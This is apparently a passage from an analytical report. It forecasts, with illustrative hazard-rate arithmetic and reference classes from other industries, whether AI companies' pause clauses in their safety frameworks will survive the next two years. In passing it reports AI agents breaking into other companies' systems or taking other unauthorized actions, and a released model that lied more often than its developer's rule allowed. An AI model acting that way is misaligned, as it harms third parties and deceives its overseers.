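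Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six existing governance systems on six qualities, including accountability and resilience. AI companies' voluntary commitments received the worst ratings, with four qualities failing and the other two strained. American regulation of medical devices that use AI received the best, with only one quality strained.

Rost suspected that governance gets harder as AI systems outgrow their overseers' ability to judge them. But the voluntary commitments cover the most capable systems and also have the weakest institutions, so Rost concedes that the six cases can't separate the effect of capability from that of weak institutions. New laws should make AI commitments last longer if weak institutions are the problem, but may help less each year if the problem is capability.

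The same comparison describes how the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a range of changes to a medical device in advance, with any change outside that range triggering a new review. An AI company could similarly agree which parts of its framework it may edit alone and which it may edit only with a regulator's approval.

### Cases that would separate the explanations

The most useful new cases would be commitments that the law enforces but the company can rewrite, as under California's law. Privacy policies are a promising source. The Federal Trade Commission has long pursued American companies that broke their published privacy promises, but companies can generally change those promises for the future. There are thousands of these policies, so a researcher could draw a random sample, set the scoring rules in advance, and count how often companies weakened their policies. Few of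 these promises would burden a company as much as a pause clause, but the study would at least show how companies treat legally enforceable promises that they can rewrite.

Direct evidence will also come from California, where companies must publish and justify every material change to their frameworks. If most changes over the next two years weaken safeguards, the rule about rewriting will look much better supported than the rule about legal backing.

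The Illinois audits will test the effect of inspection separately, because the companies, their products and many of their rivals will be the same just before and just after January 2028. If companies remove commitments in late 2027, as the platforms did before their audits, that will suggest inspection leads companies to promise less. If they keep their frameworks and the auditors find few serious violations, that will suggest inspection does more to make commitments last than the disinformation code indicates.

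Neither test will show much about pause clauses unless a company reaches a threshold before its safeguards are finished. A forecaster would then want to compare a company that could amend its clause alone with one that needed somebody else's permission, but no leading AI company is yet known to need such permission.

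## How far the forecast moves with the reference class chosen

Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 wants to estimate the chance that no one will weaken or breach a costly clause in an AI safety framework over the next two years. One such clause is OpenAI's promise to halt development of any model at the Critical level until it has specified the safeguards. The calculation below uses the durations and outcomes already given for each industry. Several of these inputs are judgment calls, and all the weights are illustrative.

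A forecaster first estimates the hazard rate, *h*, which is roughly the chance per year that a commitment still standing will fail. This is the number of failures divided by the number of years in which a failure could have happened. If *h* stays constant, the chance that a commitment survives *t* years is S(*t*) = *e*^(−*ht*), where *e* is about 2.718.

### The AI companies' record, step by step

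Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all loosened their pause clauses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Meta has too. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute called for a pause in 2023, so it may judge companies strictly, but the other three changes are easy to confirm from the companies' own documents. Meta's promise to stop development was still on METR's list of December 2025, so the change probably came around March 2026.

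| Clause | Start | End | Months | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, original | September 2023 | October 2024 | 13 | Weakened |
| Anthropic, with exception for rivals | October 2024 | February 2026 | 16 | Dropped |
| OpenAI, original | December 2023 | April 2025 | 16 | Weakened |
| OpenAI, with exception for rivals | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 | Still standing |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | February 2025 | 9 | Made optional |
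| Meta | February 2025 | About March 2026 | 13 | Weakened |

That makes five failures in 87 months, or 7.25 years. The hazard rate is 5 ÷ 7.25 = 0.69 per year, and the chance of surviving two years is exp(−0.69 × 2) = exp(−1.38), or about 25%.

OpenAI's current clause adds 20 months to the total but no failure, as nobody knows when or whether it will fail. Leaving it out would wrongly lower the estimated chance of survival to 17%, because the other five clauses all failed, after a combined 67 months. Excluding commitments that haven't failed would also leave no data for the chemical and nuclear programs, since both are still in place.

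When a law replaces a commitment, the forecaster stops counting time on that date and records no failure. This slightly overstates how well commitments hold, because governments often step in when a promise is already weakening, as happened with the biologists' agreements in 1976. The forecaster should also decide in advance what to do if a law replaces the clause being forecast. The simplest rule is to cancel the question.

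A class with no failures has a hazard rate of zero, so the formula gives it a 100% chance of survival, which two or three cases are too few to justify. A prior fixes this by adding imaginary experience to every class. The prior used here, chosen for illustration, adds one failure in five years, which brings the AI companies' total to six failures in 12.25 years.

The prior also allows for uncertainty about the hazard rate. If that uncertainty follows a gamma distribution, a standard choice for rates, the average chance of surviving two years is (*Y* ÷ (*Y* + 2))^*F*, where *F* is the number of failures and *Y* the number of years, both including the imaginary ones. For the AI companies, this is (12.25 ÷ 14.25)⁶, or 40%. With half as many imaginary failures and years, it would be 36%.

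The choice of companies affects the forecast more than the choice of prior does. Seven other companies on METR's list also have some condition for halting development or release. If each has kept its condition unchanged for a year and a half, including them adds 10.5 company-years without a failure and raises the estimated chance that the commitment survives from 40% to 60%. But most of these companies are further from building a model that would trigger a halt, so they have had less reason to change their conditions.

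### The other five classes

For chemicals and nuclear power, the calculation counts no failures in 37 years of Responsible Care and 47 years of the nuclear institute. Counting none is generous to Responsible Care, since at first nobody outside the companies checked whether they complied.

Finance has three failures in a combined 34 years of operation. The SEC's bank program lasted about four years, and the climate alliance lasted four before its members loosened the rules. LIBOR ran for 26 years before Barclays' 2012 settlement made the false estimates public, and it counts as a failure here because banks breached its rules. This class excludes broker self-regulation because the law makes membership compulsory.

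Social media has three failures in a combined 24 years. The disinformation code failed after 6.5 years, Twitter's membership of it after about one, and Meta's American fact-checking after eight. The hate speech code adds 8.5 years without a failure before it came under the Digital Services Act. Counting that transition as a failure would lower the chance of survival from 77% to 72%.

The biotechnology class has no failures in a combined 3.6 years from three cases: the recombinant DNA moratorium, the flu researchers' pause and the call not to build mirror bacteria. He Jiankui doesn't count as a failure because he had made no promise.

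Corporate pledges need a different method because the researchers counted how many companies met a deadline. About 61% of companies met their emissions targets for 2020. Assuming the targets ran for five years on average, 0.61 = exp(−5*h*), so *h* is 0.099 and a pledge's chance of surviving two years is 82%.

| Class | Failures | Years at risk | Hazard rate per year | Two-year survival, no prior | Two-year survival, with prior |
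|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals and nuclear power | 0 | 84 | 0 | 100% | 98% |
| Finance | 3 | 34 | 0.088 | 84% | 82% |
| Social media | 3 | 24 | 0.125 | 78% | 77% |
| Biotechnology moratoria | 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 100% | 81% |
| Corporate pledges at large | 39% of companies | 5 per company (assumed) | 0.099 | 82% | 82% |
| AI companies' own record | 5 | 7.25 | 0.69 | 25% | 40% |

Four of the six classes give forecasts between 77% and 82%, even though the industries have little in common. Most of the variation comes from whether the forecast uses the AI companies' own record or one of the other classes.

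The four figures are similar partly by luck, because each depends on what the forecaster counts. The figure for corporate pledges would be 90% if the emissions targets had run for nine years instead of five. It would be 32% if the forecaster used the Better Chicken Commitment, of which companies had met only 6%, again assuming five years.

### Combining the classes

A forecaster who can't choose one class can give each a weight, which is the probability that its hazard rate is the right one for the clause. An illustrative set gives 40% to the AI companies' own record, 15% each to finance and social media, and 10% each to the other three. The combined forecast is the sum of each weight times that class's survival chance:

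0.40 × 0.404 + 0.15 × 0.819 + 0.15 × 0.766 + 0.10 × 0.811 + 0.10 × 0.819 + 0.10 × 0.978 = 0.66

So the clause has about a 66% chance of surviving two years. This figure is uncertain because the forecaster may have the wrong class, and even the right class may have too few cases to estimate its hazard rate precisely. The forecaster can separate these two sources of uncertainty using variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

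The variance within a class comes from the same gamma distribution. For the AI companies, the average of the squared survival chance is (12.25 ÷ 16.25)⁶ = 0.184. Subtracting the square of the average chance, 0.404² = 0.163, leaves a variance of 0.021. The average across all six classes, using the weights above, is 0.013.

The variance between classes is the weighted average of the squared difference between each class's survival chance and the overall mean of 0.66. The AI companies contribute 0.40 × (0.404 − 0.66)² = 0.026, and all six classes together contribute 0.047. Adding the variance within classes brings the total to 0.060, so the choice of class accounts for 78% of the total variance.

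The forecast's standard deviation is about 24 percentage points. Knowing which class was right would reduce it to about 11 points on average. A forecaster would therefore gain more from working out which industries are relevant than from finding a few more cases in each.

Other weights change the forecast a good deal, but they hardly affect this conclusion:

| Illustrative weights | Two-year survival | Share of variance due to class choice |
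|---|---|---|
| 40% AI record, 15% each finance and social media, 10% each for the rest | 66% | 78% |
| Equal weights | 77% | 75% |
| 70% AI record, 6% each for the rest | 53% | 71% |
| 40% chemicals and nuclear power, 10% AI record, 12.5% each for the rest | 83% | 79% |

The AI companies copy one another, so their record probably contains less evidence than it seems to. If we count only half of their failures and half of their years to allow for this, the first forecast rises from 66% to 69% and the share due to class choice falls from 78% to 65%.

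### Changing the test instead

The forecasts so far use the wording test, with known breaches added. Years at risk are less useful for the restraint test, because a firm can pass or fail it only under pressure. A forecaster can instead count passes and failures, adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure as a prior.

The AI companies have done much better on restraint than on wording. OpenAI passed twice, when it paused training in August 2026 and when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic passed when it shut down its riskier training environments that summer, and it is passing so far on the pretraining delay it announced in November. On 30 November it went further and paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The two November decisions count as one because they came so close together.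 xAI failed when it released a model that lied more often than its own rule allowed. This count excludes OpenAI's release of Astra, which was a mixed result.

That is four passes and one failure, so the chance of passing the next test is (4 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2), or 71%. The table uses the same method for the other classes except corporate pledges. Companies met 64% of cage-free pledges and 6% of chicken pledges, and the table uses the midpoint. The classifications are illustrative.

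| Class | Wording test, two years | Restraint record | Restraint test, pressed once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals and nuclear power | 98% | 0 of 1 (Peach Bottom) | 33% |
| Finance | 82% | 0 of 3 (Bear Stearns, climate alliance, LIBOR banks) | 20% |
| Social media | 77% | Not tested | 50%, from the prior alone |
| Biotechnology moratoria | 81% | 2 of 2 (DNA moratorium, flu pause) | 75% |
| Corporate pledges at large | 82% | 64% and 6% of pledges met | 35% |
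| AI companies' own record | 40% | 4 of 5 | 71% |

Changing the test moves the forecast more, on average, than changing the reference class. Within the same class, switching from the wording test to the restraint test moves the forecast by an average of 40 points. Switching between two classes moves it by an average of 20 points on the wording test and 27 on the restraint test. The choice of class still matters, because the largest gap between classes on the wording test is nearly 60 points.

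The classes also rank differently on the two tests. The nuclear and chemical programs have the best record on wording but failed their only restraint case, Peach Bottom. The AI companies have the worst record on wording and the second best on restraint. Raising the weight on the AI companies' record from 40% to 70% lowers the wording forecast from 66% to 53% but raises the restraint forecast from 53% to 63%.

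The 71% for AI companies is fragile, however, because all four passes came within a few months of each other, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems or taken other unauthorized actions. It is also the chance of passing a single test. Under the same assumptions, a company would have a 54% chance of passing two in a row and a 42% chance of passing three. OpenAI faced two such tests between August and September 2026 alone, so a company could easily face more than three in two years.

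### Does combining analogies work?

Researchers have tested several ways of combining past cases. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. One group used their unaided judgment. A second group listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each one was, and matched its result to one of the possible outcomes. An administrator then turned the second group's answers into a forecast.

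The unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, while the structured forecasts were right 46% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Those experts may have known more, so their higher accuracy may not be due entirely to the method.

*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) reports two tests closer to the weighting used here. In the first, on private-equity investments, a whole reference class worked better than a few analogies the investor already had in mind. In the second, a method that accounts for how similar each past film is to the new one forecast film revenues better than regression models did.

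Executives seem to need help using reference classes. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes an exercise in which a private-equity group expected a return of about 50% on an investment, more than double its figure for the most similar past investments. This shows that the group was optimistic compared with past investments, but not that the lower figure proved right. The head of a film studio told the magazine that he typically used one past film to forecast a new one's revenue, and had never used more than two.

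A film forecaster can check a weighting scheme against hundreds of box-office results, but nobody can do that for AI commitments. The film result therefore supports weighting by similarity, but not any particular weights.

Later experiments found smaller gains for individuals. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) recruited 55 experts to forecast two government programs in an EU country, one that subsidized laptops for students and one that taught parents about internet safety. A simplified version of structured analogies improved accuracy by 8.4% over unaided judgment. The Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own, improved it by 27%. Five experts who discussed their analogies over dinner improved it most, by 54.4%, but they were only one group.

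Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, gave business students a disguised description of a real space mission and asked how many of its goals it would achieve. There were five possible answers, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Of the 53 students working alone, 12 (22.64%) answered correctly, as did 12 of the 44 (27.27%) who used analogies. The apparent improvement comes entirely from the second group being smaller.

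The evidence that pooling analogies in groups improves forecasts is promising but limited. Groups of students that pooled their analogies were right 57% of the time, but there were only seven or eight groups, and the students had already answered the same question twice. Green and Armstrong found that collaboration didn't help.

AI models could do some of this work. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested whether different instructions made language models better forecasters. Telling them to start with a base rate changed their average error by only 0.007, and no instruction made a reliable difference after the researchers corrected for the number of instructions they had tried. Models have improved a lot since then, so newer ones may respond differently.

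*Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* found that people often missed useful analogies but rarely misapplied one. Language models identified the useful ones but often added others that sounded plausible and didn't fit. The researchers suggest having the model propose analogies and people choose among them. This would help only a little with AI commitments, where people already have plenty of candidate analogies and disagree about which ones fit.

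### Testing the older classes on AI

One way to choose among the classes is to check how well they would have predicted what AI companies did. Suppose a forecaster in September 2023 had used the same method and prior with only the five older classes and data up to that date. Weighting those classes equally, the forecaster would have given a pause clause an 86% chance of surviving two years.

All four clauses that AI companies first wrote failed within two years. If the companies had acted independently, the chance of this would have been 0.14⁴, or less than one in 2,000. But they copy one another, and with the invented correlation of 0.5 used earlier, four companies count as about 1.6 independent cases. The chance of all four failing is then 0.14^1.6, or roughly 4%.

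Even after a large discount for copying, the older industries predicted the AI companies' wording badly, which is a good reason to give the AI record more weight than an equal split would. The older classes may still be useful for predicting restraint, since almost nothing had tested the AI companies' restraint before the summer of 2026.

The next two years may also differ from the last three. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists six companies whose frameworks indicate that they consider how risky their models are compared with competitors'. Once a clause has an exception for rivals, a company may be able to use that instead of rewriting the clause. California also now requires a public justification for material changes. If these differences halved the AI companies' hazard rate, their two-year survival chance would rise from 40% to 62%, and the first combined forecast from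 66% to 75%.

On the other hand, OpenAI's models have reached the level at which its clause applies, so keeping it now costs money. OpenAI has also said it is rewriting its framework, so the text will probably change within two years. The forecast may then depend mainly on whether people judge the new version weaker.

### Is the precision false?

A figure such as 66% is partly a guess, although it looks like a measurement. The weights and the prior are invented, and a different way of counting companies moved one class by 20 points. The outcome may also be unclear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing. Two honest judges could disagree about whether a company had breached a clause like that.

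LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view* summarizes a more basic objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He calls it "reference class tennis" when two people each think it obvious that an event belongs in a different class and neither can settle the matter. The experiments that support the outside view mostly compared very similar events, such as one year's Christmas shopping and the next, but AI commitments are much less like their precedents.

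Weighting the reference classes can't settle which one fits best, but it shows how much the choice changes the forecast. If one forecaster gives the AI record 40% of the weight and another gives it 70%, their forecasts differ by 13 points. They may disagree far more about what counts as keeping a commitment. If so, they should agree on that definition before they argue about the class.

Some conclusions also hold under almost any weights. A weighted average can't fall outside the range of its parts, so with this prior the wording forecast must lie between 40% and 98%. If the rest of the weight is split evenly, the forecast falls below 50% only when the AI companies' record gets more than 78%. The forecast rises above 90% only when chemicals and nuclear power get more than 55% of the weight, even if the AI companies' record gets none. Few people who have compared the cases would defend either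 weighting.

All four sets of weights give the clause less than a 90% chance of surviving, so a regulator who would rely on it only at 90% or higher doesn't need to choose a reference class. A regulator who needed only 70% would have to choose, because two of the forecasts are above that level and two are below it.
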